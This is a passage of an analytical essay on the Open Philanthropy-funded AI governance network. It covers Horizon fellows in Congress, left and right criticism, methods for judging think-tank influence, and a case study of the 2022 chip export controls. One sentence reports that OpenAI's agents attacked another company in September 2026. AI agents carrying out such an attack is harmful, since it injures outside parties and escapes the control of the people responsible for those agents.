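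Horizon's supporters can also point out that other fellowships work similarly. TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder modelled it on a programme, named after the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, that brings medical professionals to Congress. One TechCongress fellow, Victoria Houed, had hoped to work on consumer protection but was placed in the Speaker's office, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Her case supports the claim that hosts decide what fellows do. It also shows why critics care who pays fellows, since a fellow can help write something important.

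The comparison fits the 2022 trial less well, because its organisers particularly wanted people who shared Open Philanthropy's long-term focus. Horizon now says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. If that is true, it has dropped the feature of the trial that most resembled buying influence, though people who share the funder's outlook may still be more likely to apply.

Fellows disagree with one another. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a source close to Horizon who found a wide range of views among them, including scepticism about effective altruism. The source based this on social contact, but some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and burdensome regulation. A donor trying to place loyal advocates would have chosen different people,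 or at least told these fellows to keep quiet.

### Whether long-term risks displaced present harms

Politico reported that critics feared attention to distant dangers would divert Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies. This is plausible because congressional staff have little time for AI and may spend all of it on one kind of risk.

To show that this happened, critics would need to find a bill, such as one on discrimination or privacy, that stalled because staff had turned to catastrophic risk. Lazzaro's summary includes no such case. Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told the Chronicle that fellows' subjects included technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity. He chose those examples, so they don't show what most fellows did, but the programme plainly allowed work on present harms.

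Later events also make it hard to blame the fellows for the neglect of these subjects. In March 2026 the Trump administration published recommendations to Congress on AI. Smith (2026) points out in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that they omit algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental effects and privacy for adults. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and fierce critic of the effective altruist network, was one of their lead architects. An administration hostile to the network thus left out the same subjects that critics had accused the network of displacing. This shows that present harms can be neglected without longtermist influence, though it doesn't settle what happened in 2023.

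### Whether the proposals favoured leading companies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued in Politico's investigation that a licensing system would protect the large firms in Open Philanthropy's network, because only some companies could meet its demands. If a licence cost a hypothetical $5 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might give up. The requirement would have this effect even if everyone who proposed it sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

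The charge looked stronger in 2023, when chief executives were telling the Senate that they supported regulation. The companies have since split over it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to a political fund that opposes candidates who favour safety laws. If these laws mainly protected the leading companies, it would be odd for the president of one of them to fund the opposition.

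According to 404 Media, SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Start-ups below that threshold are exempt from this requirement, so Raji's objection to licensing doesn't apply to laws like this one.

The funder's financial interest is a fair concern. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes's report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the donated holding at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. This answers the suggestion that he is enriching himself, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Its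 grantees should therefore disclose the connection when they advise on rules that affect the company.

### The complaint from the left and from the right

A left-wing version of the objection appeared five months before Politico's article. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that public documents showed longtermists were key players in the 2022 chip export controls. The magazine's follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), accused Biden's White House of having an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks, especially CSET. Whether CSET's staff actually brought about the controls is a separate question. Jacobin mainly objected that fear of AI in authoritarian hands had led these people to promote economic conflict, a complaint that better disclosure would not resolve.

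The conservative Washington Examiner also looked at export controls when it investigated Horizon in 2025. It found published profiles of two fellows who had worked on them, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

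We can't tell from this whether the fellow changed anything. Many people who worry about national security already favoured chip controls, and Banks may have wanted a fellow who could help with a bill he would have introduced anyway. A change in the office's position after the fellow arrived would be better evidence.

The Examiner also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert "its staffers into Congress". Yet the Examiner worried about people who wanted to restrict AI companies' suppliers, and Jacobin worried about people who were too hostile to China. These critics disagree about which way the network pushes policy, but they could all support a rule that made its work more transparent.

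### Attacks from the Trump administration and investors

By late 2025, officials were attacking the network in much harsher terms. On 14 October Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and said safety groups were using their influence in California to impose laws on the whole country.

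The following month Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who found that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had influenced public opinion. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But China and the United States differ in so many ways that this comparison is almost useless for judging the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about the risks.

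Investors and officials also objected to government staff going to work for AI companies. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Biden administration's approach to AI "absolutely horrifying". When a video of the remark resurfaced in early 2026, Sacks agreed and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Such moves give critics a reason to ask whether officials favoured a future employer, though they don't show that anyone did.

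An episode in April 2026 better supports the charge of concealment, although it concerns public advocacy rather than fellowships. The Dossier, a partisan website, reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, an apparently grassroots group aimed at conservatives. The site said NBC News had confirmed the group's origins and its purpose of making AI safety more acceptable to conservatives. Sacks called the group "a censorship power play". A conservative who joined without knowing who had founded it would have good reason to feel misled.

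In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of extinction, the administration turned against effective altruism as a whole. The Pentagon adopted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, describes a White House memo, first reported by Axios, that called the movement globalist and sectarian. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared it to Marxism.

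*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleged a premeditated campaign for a slowdown. Its evidence includes shared donors, past jobs and one organiser's account on an effective altruist forum. These connections show that the people knew one another and often agreed, but not that they planned the campaign together. They also don't change the fact that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

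In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, answered the Pentagon by pointing to the lives the movement's charities have saved. He defends the charities well but doesn't address who should pay a senator's advisers.

### Effects on placements and policy

The criticism did not noticeably reduce placements. Horizon's expenses rose from about $4.2 million in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable, and the number of fellows kept growing. By the Examiner's count in 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so Republicans were evidently willing to take them. Horizon might have grown faster without the bad press, but there is no good way to measure that.

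Any effect the objection had on policy is also hard to find. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, but technology companies had their own reasons to oppose it. Trump's order against state AI laws came a month after Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but Congress had already considered blocking such laws in June 2025, so Sacks was probably defending a policy the administration already wanted. New York completed the RAISE Act despite the attacks. In autumn 2026, a poll quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

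## How anyone can tell whether a think tank changed a policy

Supporters and critics of the AI governance network tend to assume that it changed policy. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) notes that think tanks and their detractors are equally fond of stories about experts who shaped a major decision, and argues that think tanks have less influence than they claim. Neither side has much reason to check, because supporters need the influence to justify the funding and critics need it to justify their alarm. There are several ways to check, some much better than others.

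### Counts and rankings

The easiest method is to count reports, press mentions and appearances before legislative committees. The political scientist Donald Abelson found that think tank directors discuss these numbers differently depending on their audience. The head of a Canadian think tank told him that measuring its impact on policy was "virtually impossible", but in public, where directors want to impress donors, they often claim enormous influence and cite the numbers. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson objects that publications and testimony are outputs, while influence is about outcomes, meaning the decisions policymakers make. CSET published 120 reports in its first years, but that count doesn't show that anyone in government acted differently.

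Counts of media mentions and congressional testimony can make a think tank look more influential than it is. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, searched the Washington Post for references to welfare reform in early 2002. Four think tanks had a total of 12 mentions, while four universities with well-known welfare scholars had two. Rich offers this only as a crude sign of activity, and think tanks put far more effort into publicity than universities do. On testimony, LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* reports that committees call more witnesses from these think tanks on issues that divide the parties. Party-aligned think tanks may therefore testify more often because Congress has become more divided, not because their experts have become more persuasive.

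Counts can also miss influence altogether. In the Niskanen Center's *how think tanks drive polarization and policy*, the political scientist E.J. Fagan points out that some very important think tanks have YouTube videos with only about a thousand views, because they mostly work as substitute staff for policymakers. *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (Bressan and Hoxtell, 2023), a study based on interviews with think tanks around the world, describes a two-year project whose recommendations few people seemed to have read, but which the incoming Biden administration then adopted as part of its platform.

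Rankings of think tanks rely on opinions rather than counts. The best known is the University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index, which polls people around the world. Abelson says that critics widely see its results as arbitrary and impressionistic, that it includes many organisations that aren't think tanks, and that the large, wealthy groups at the top use their position to raise more money. Rich's ratings are more useful because he asked congressional staff and journalists, who at least deal with think tanks at work. But his ratings also measure reputation, and a think tank can gain a reputation for influence by appearing on television often.

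### Citations and borrowed wording

A citation in a government document is better evidence, since it suggests that whoever wrote the document knew of the report. Researchers often look for citations in Overton, a database launched in 2019. Szomszor and Adie (2022) explain in *Overton* that the database's software crawls the websites of governments, think tanks, charities and international bodies, collects their public documents and extracts the references. Adie works for Overton, but Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), who do not, describe the method in much the same way in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*. The software looks up academic references in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, and checks references to policy documents against the documents already in the database. Overton therefore records an official's use of a think-tank report only if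 the official cited it in a public document, the database holds both documents, and the software recognises the reference.

Murat and colleagues examined 17.5 million documents in the June 2025 version of Overton, a database of policy documents. Overton had recorded references to other policy documents in only 7.4 per cent of government documents, compared with 38 per cent of those from think tanks. Officials may seldom use such reports, or they may use them without citing them. Overton also has few documents from before 2009 and works best on Western styles of reference, though these limitations matter little for recent American AI policy. Uncited use is a serious problem, because a private memo to a minister or a senator never enters the database.

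Overton also counts think-tank reports as policy documents. According to Murat and colleagues' figures, think tanks produce 6 per cent of the documents but about a fifth of those that cite another policy document. A think tank could therefore collect many "policy citations" almost entirely from other think tanks.

Even a real government citation may show only that an official found a report convenient. In the working paper *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) analysed about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on science, those documents came from think tanks more often than from any other source, so think tanks evidently supply information that officials use. But congressional committees favoured left-leaning think tanks when Democrats were in control and right-leaning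 ones when Republicans were. Elections decide who controls Congress, so much of this pattern must come from committees choosing experts who already agree with them.

Comparing the text of a proposal with the text of a rule can help show whether the proposal influenced the rule. Suppose a think tank recommends requiring an export licence for any machine tool accurate to within 4.3 microns, and a rule with exactly that threshold appears a year later. If nobody else had suggested such an odd number, the drafters probably took it from the think tank. If the number comes from an industry standard, the match is weak evidence. An official may also have told the think tank what the agency was planning. And officials who accept an idea often put it in their own words, which a search for matching text will miss.

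A change between two drafts is stronger evidence of a think tank's influence than a match between its proposal and the final text. Green-Lowe's claim that three senior members of Congress accepted CAIP's edits could be checked this way if he had named the members. Even then, the drafts would show where the wording came from, but not whether the bill would have existed without CAIP.

### People in office and what they remember

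Capacity-building works mainly through people, so its supporters count placements and careers. These figures test the early steps in the theory of change. If most of Horizon's fellows had failed to find a host or had left policy within a year, its donors could have concluded that the strategy was failing. High placement and retention rates rule out that kind of failure, but they don't show that any decision changed. An office may also have picked a fellow who already shared its views.

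Retention can also mislead. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes organisations that train young writers and activists and then regularly lose them to more prominent employers. These organisations look unstable, but much of their value lies in the people who leave. Matheny's move from CSET to the White House was a success of this kind.

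One way to find out whether a person or a report influenced a decision is to ask the officials who made it. Bressan and Hoxtell consider this the only direct measure of impact among those that think tanks commonly use. One think tank they studied asks its staff to rate each activity by whether it gave the target new knowledge, changed their opinion or led them to act. The distinction is useful, even though the staff are rating their own work, because an official who calls a briefing excellent may have learned something from it and still done exactly what they had intended to do.

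Officials can be wrong about their own reasons, or may not want to be candid about them. They may overstate the experts' role to credit a friend or to make a political decision look like an expert one. An official who wants the credit, or fears a story about outside influence, may leave the experts out. An account is more credible if the official gains nothing by it and a colleague, asked separately, remembers the same thing. Rich quotes the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who thought insiders' testimony should be treated sceptically but not ignored.

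In *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology), a former congressional staffer reports that nearly all the staff interviewed put guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists ahead of expertise from universities and think tanks. This suggests that estimates of a think tank's influence in Congress should start low, although an expert could still matter a lot on a technical subject that party leaders had ignored.

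### Process tracing

Process tracing uses all these kinds of evidence to test a claim about a single case. An investigator sets out the claim and rival explanations, works out what records each would have left, and looks for them. A record is useful to the extent that one explanation predicts it and the others don't.

Rich (2009), in *Policy Influence*, describes how Paul Weyrich, who worked for a Republican senator in 1971, received a careful analysis of the government's supersonic airliner programme from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) days after the Senate had voted. Weyrich learned that AEI had delayed it to avoid influencing the vote, because Congress had earlier investigated the AEI president's part in a presidential campaign. In frustration, he and a friend, Edwin Feulner, went on to found the Heritage Foundation, which set out to inform Congress before it voted.

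A claim that AEI's analysis changed the vote can be true only if the analysis, or at least its main points, reached somebody in the Senate beforehand. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim has to get through it to stay under consideration. This claim fails, unless an earlier draft had circulated privately. If the analysis had arrived a week before the vote, the claim would have passed, but that would hardly be a reason to believe it, since many documents reach the Senate the week before a vote and most of them change nothing.

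The historian might find that a senator who had publicly promised to vote one way switched sides the day after an adviser recommended it in a memo. The memo's cost estimate might contain an arithmetical mistake that otherwise appears only in AEI's analysis. Looking for such evidence is called a smoking-gun test. The memo would be very unlikely to exist if the analysis had played no part, so finding it would nearly prove that the analysis influenced that senator. Failing to find one would prove little, since most advice leaves no such trace. The historian would still have to ask whether the senator had a different reason to switch, such as a deal with the party's leaders, and whether one vote decided the result.

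Claims that a think tank changed a policy usually pass the hoop tests, because its experts had published something relevant and knew somebody in the right office. Passing several of these tests is much weaker evidence than a smoking gun if a rival explanation would also have passed them, but people treat the two as equivalent.

### Comparison with cases that lacked the experts

The best evidence would show what happened where the experts were absent. Fellowships make this possible because more congressional offices have wanted fellows than could get one. A researcher could compare the bills and amendments of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that missed out, before and after the fellows arrived. This would be much fairer than a comparison with offices that never asked for a fellow. But fellows who can choose their office may pick the ones already doing the most. Assigning fellows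 at random would solve that problem, though few fellows would like it. Studies of legislators and their staff come closest to this comparison.

A single national decision is harder to explain, because no second country is the same in every other respect. Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that used similar methods. Supporters of health care reform and supporters of a cap on carbon emissions both spent years building coalitions, sought business support and worked out detailed policies. The health bill became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck". Someone who studied only the health campaign might instead conclude that its methods worked.

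### Why the evidence is often missing

One difficulty for every method is that many think tanks claim credit for a successful policy. By Rich's count, the number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by the end of the century. When Congress was considering the renewal of the 1996 welfare law, think tanks published studies in favour of everything from more child care subsidies to the promotion of marriage, so at least one of them could show that it had recommended whatever Congress did.

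Another difficulty is that politicians may choose the experts after choosing the policy. Rich (2001) describes an older view in which Congress and the press give attention to experts they find helpful. In *The Quiet Power Behind Policy*, Gilman rejects the stronger view that policy intellectuals merely legitimise decisions made elsewhere as too cynical, because they also affect which problems people think are worth solving. A further reason to reject it is that a politician who has decided to restrict something may have no idea how to do it, so an expert who had no effect on the aim could have a large effect on the details.

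Influence can also take decades. Kingdon thought research mostly affects the general climate of ideas, which searches for citations or copied text can't reliably detect. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to playing Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where advocates spin the cylinder every day and nearly always nothing happens. Their preparation matters when an opportunity comes, but their success also depends on luck, and he thinks people "almost always overinterpret" political victories.

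Influence is hardest to find when it stops something. If an adviser persuades an agency to drop a harmful clause, the published rule contains no sign of it. An early draft with the clause, the adviser's objection and a later draft without the clause would be strong evidence, but agencies rarely publish such drafts. As a result, the public record understates what officials achieve, and anyone can claim to have prevented something that was never going to happen.

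Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should stop trying to prove that particular projects worked. They recommend judging whole portfolios over many years, and organisations by their ability to adapt and whether people in their field trust them. They describe this as a craft, like an intelligence analyst's work with unreliable sources. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired the article but noted that it has few data or citations and relies on their experience. A professional evaluator replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the field has tools besides randomised trials. *Assessing advocacy*, from the same journal, offers a framework of nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to support a funder's intuition.

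Teles and Schmitt's advice is sensible for a funder deciding whom to support next, but less helpful to a member of the public who wants to know whether a foundation's money changed a law. It relies on trained judgment, often that of the grant officer who chose the grantee, and they warn that close relationships make assessments too generous. If a funder can always explain ten years without results by saying that the right opportunity hasn't come yet, nothing could show that the strategy had failed. A funder could avoid this by writing down in advance what it expects to see after five years and what would change its mind.

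### A worked illustration of credit

Even with perfect evidence, people would disagree about how much credit to give. Suppose an agency had a 60 per cent chance of issuing a rule and a group of experts raised it to 80 per cent. The agency issues the rule, and everyone agrees that it does 100 units of good.

The experts can't claim all 100 units, because the agency would probably have issued the rule without them. They raised the chance of the rule from 60% to 80%, so the expected value of their work, judged before the decision, was 20 units. Out of 100 such cases, the agency would issue the rule anyway in 60, issue it because of the experts in 20, and not issue it in the other 20. Once we know that the agency issued the rule, the chance that the experts made the difference is therefore 20 in 80, or a quarter. This assumes that they never led the agency to drop a rule it would otherwise have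 issued.

| Chance without the experts | Chance with them | Increase | Chance they made the difference, given that the rule was issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 25% |
| 75% | 80% | 5 points | about 6% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the counterfactual in the first column, which nobody can observe, so honest supporters and critics could agree about everything the experts did and still reach answers that differ by a factor of eight.

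Credit is also hard to divide when several groups contribute. If three groups each supplied something essential, and the chance of the policy change would have stayed at 60 per cent had any one of them been absent, each can truthfully claim the full 20-point increase. Their claims then add up to 60 points. A funder that supports all three and adds up their annual reports will believe it achieved three times as much as it did.

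The experts may also have changed when the rule was adopted or what it said, rather than how likely it was to be adopted. They can claim one year of the rule's benefits if it would have come a year later without them, or the difference between the two versions if they made a crude rule more precise. Either way, they share the blame if the rule does harm.

### What to ask of each case

A claim that the AI governance network changed a policy needs answers to these questions:

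- Who already wanted the policy, and how likely was it before the experts became involved?
- Did their proposal, or someone they had trained, reach the people deciding before the decision?
- Does the final policy contain anything distinctive that can be traced to them rather than to another source?
- Do officials with no reason to flatter them say that they changed what the government did, and do the records agree?
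- What would the strongest rival explanation predict, and does the evidence fit it better?
- Did the policy last, and did it do what its supporters wanted?

The last question is easy to forget after a victory. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous but was undone over the following years. The same questions apply to a law that lobbyists claim as a win.

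## Did the experts bring about the October 2022 chip export controls?

The October 2022 chip export controls are the best-known success claimed for capacity-building, and Jacobin's complaint about a new cold war with China also assumes that capacity-building produced them. CSET published papers in 2019 and 2020 about restricting China's access to chip technology. Several of its staff joined the White House in 2021, and the government imposed the controls the next year. This sequence passes the hoop tests, but it would look much the same if Biden's team had already wanted the controls and had hired people who knew how to write them.

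### What the rules restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the new rules on 7 October. They made it very hard for anyone in China to buy the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips. Companies could still apply for a licence, but in most cases officials would start with a presumption of refusal.

Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in October 2022, explains which chips the rule covered. A chip had to perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition excluded chips designed to work in a single machine, such as a games console, but covered those that companies link together in data centres to train large AI models.

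The controls also applied to chips that never passed through the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the government can restrict goods made abroad if American technology or software went into making them. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, explained in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that a Chinese company could no longer design a restricted chip and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it.

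Chipmakers label each generation of production methods in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rule restricted equipment for factories in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and set similar limits for memory chips. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced the presumption of denial, while officials would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help these factories. Chinese firms that tried to build their own chip-making machines would have trouble getting American parts. Estevez said the rule left China free to make older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, for things like washing machines.

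The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), mainly on military grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens, and had stated its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. The bureau cited urgency as its reason for not asking for public comments before the equipment controls took effect. Outsiders therefore had no published draft to compare with the final text, and that comparison would have been some of the best evidence of who shaped the rule.

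### What the experts had proposed

CSET took an interest in the subject almost immediately. Its *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), a letter dated 10 January, warned a senior Commerce official of the risks if democracies lost their lead in AI. Open Philanthropy recommended CSET's founding grant the same month.

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (December 2019), Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, identified photolithography machines as the weakest point in China's chip supply chain. These machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only one Dutch company and one Japanese company sold the kinds that advanced chip factories needed. Khan thought that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all refused to sell China the equipment for chips at 45 nanometres and below, its factories would eventually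 manage 90 nanometres at best. AI chips were typically at 16 nanometres or smaller. The United States already required licences for photolithography equipment of this kind but often granted them, so he suggested a presumption of denial. He also warned that equipment makers would lose sales and might move abroad, and that China might retaliate.

Two months later his colleague Carrick Flynn compared the possible targets for export controls in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He concluded that restricting general AI software would fail and would damage American research. He considered chip-making equipment the best target because a few firms in allied countries made nearly all of it, and China would find it very hard to copy or steal.

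Flynn did not want broad controls on the chips themselves, because he thought that unless the equipment controls came first, a chip ban would push China into making its own. His example was the Obama administration's ban on selling Intel's Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. China used locally designed processors to build TaihuLight, which was soon the fastest supercomputer in the world.

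*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), published with the Brookings Institution, repeated the case for denying China chipmaking equipment. A later CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommended controls on chips for military AI, weapons design and surveillance, but said the allies should "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

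Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar, contributed an argument about AI rather than supply chains. In 2020 researchers published "scaling laws", which describe how AI models steadily improve with more computing power. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power. If he was right, whoever controlled the chips could affect how fast a rival's AI improved.

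These ideas soon reached Congress. Matheny urged a House committee in September 2020 to support joint controls on chip-making equipment, and CSET's *Saif Khan* records that Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study AI and defence, reached a similar view. Hdeel Abdelhady, a lawyer, quotes one of its reports recommending controls to protect allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". But Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET, so the commission's view was not independent of CSET's.

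### From the White House to the rule

The best account of what happened next is a March 2026 study of Biden's China policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank whose researchers interviewed many former officials. The Wire China, a business magazine, also spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously. The two accounts agree on most points, but they probably relied on some of the same people, and supporters of the controls are well represented in both.

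Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the technology team at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Khan and Buchanan also joined the White House, as did Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had led research at the national security commission. According to The Wire China, the group had been told during the transition to start work on controls for chip-making equipment.

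They worked quickly at first. McGuire and Chhabra led a study of the supply chain's choke points and the legal powers the government could use. By the summer of 2021 they had set out their approach in an internal paper, which the government's most senior security officials approved. A first plan was ready by late 2021.

The rule came out about ten months after that. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to a dispute between departments. The NSC, the Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy wanted stronger controls than the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative did. Treasury officials believed China would catch up anyway, so America would have more leverage if China kept depending on American chips. They thought a ban would encourage China to build its own industry. Flynn had made quite a similar argument in 2020, though he had tied it to the absence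 of equipment controls, and his former colleagues were now arguing against it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would issue the rule, leaned towards the Treasury's view.

Nvidia, which designs most of the best AI chips, lobbied hard against the plan. One NSC official called its effort a "scorched-earth campaign", though the official had fought Nvidia for a year and was unlikely to be impartial. The Wire China reports that Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, and two other equipment makers hired a well-known lobbyist to fight the restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment says equipment makers were generally more supportive because they sold less to China, but Khan's figures from 2019 show that China provided 30 per cent of Applied Materials' revenue, while The Wire China puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 at only 21 per cent.

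According to The Wire China, Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Meanwhile Nvidia was preparing to produce its most powerful chip yet, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China responded by sending almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone and firing missiles into the surrounding sea. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official told The Wire China that China's military exercises made the controls more urgent, though the controls were not a direct response to them. On 26 August the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its two best chips, and the full rule followed six weeks later.

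The bureau's claim of urgency looks a little odd, since the plan had existed for most of a year. China was already using supercomputers for weapons before October 2022, though the H100 and the crisis over Taiwan were new.

### What Buchanan and Chhabra say about it

Buchanan gave his own account in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and China. He said a small group arrived in 2021 with a conviction about compute that it couldn't yet prove. He said Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope" while most of Washington was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan was proud that they had acted before the rest of the world paid attention to AI.

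Buchanan's verdict that the policy has held up well is weak evidence because he was judging his own work. Some of what he said is more useful because it doesn't flatter him. He recalled a meeting in which a colleague called him "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had the theory but everyone else there was dealing with practice. He said the theory had not been that difficult, and that he and others had written it down in 2019 and 2020. Getting the government to act was the slow part. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's timeline, in which the group settled its approach within months and then argued about it for more than a year.

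Chhabra's account has a similar problem, because he now runs national security policy at Anthropic, which supports export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the group had AI models very much in mind in 2022, but that the easiest argument for others to understand was that computers using these chips could model nuclear explosions. He said this was true, but that such work did not use enough chips for export controls to really affect it. Buchanan also said the official reasons were true, and that the policy made sense even for someone who did not expect very powerful AI.

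We therefore can't tell from the rule's stated reasons whose idea it was. The published text would read the same whether the group cared mainly about AI and chose to talk about weapons, or the Pentagon's worries had driven the policy from the start.

Better evidence came from a former Commerce official, who told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and had stretched existing law as far as it would go. Commerce had been among the doubters, so this official had less reason than most to exaggerate Chhabra's role. Allen, who worked for a different think tank, told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside bodies on the subject.

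### Rival explanations

Washington may already have been set on restricting China's chip industry, whoever was in the White House, but the many people who were worried did not agree on a remedy. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) called for a new approach to high-end technology exports in the same month as Khan and Flynn's Brookings paper. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, divided the debate over chip-making equipment into three camps, which wanted no restrictions, a balance, or separation of the two countries' industries, and she found policymakers far apart. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, opposed acting without allies (ITIF 2020).

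By 2022 officials' views were closer together. The Carnegie Endowment found that the departments agreed that some controls were needed but disagreed about how far to go. Some kind of rule would therefore probably have come without the CSET group, though not necessarily the same one.

The Trump administration's measures are a stronger rival explanation for the controls. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This had little effect at first, because companies said that chips made outside the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC supplying Huawei. It then blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by ASML, the company that makes the most advanced photolithography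 machines.

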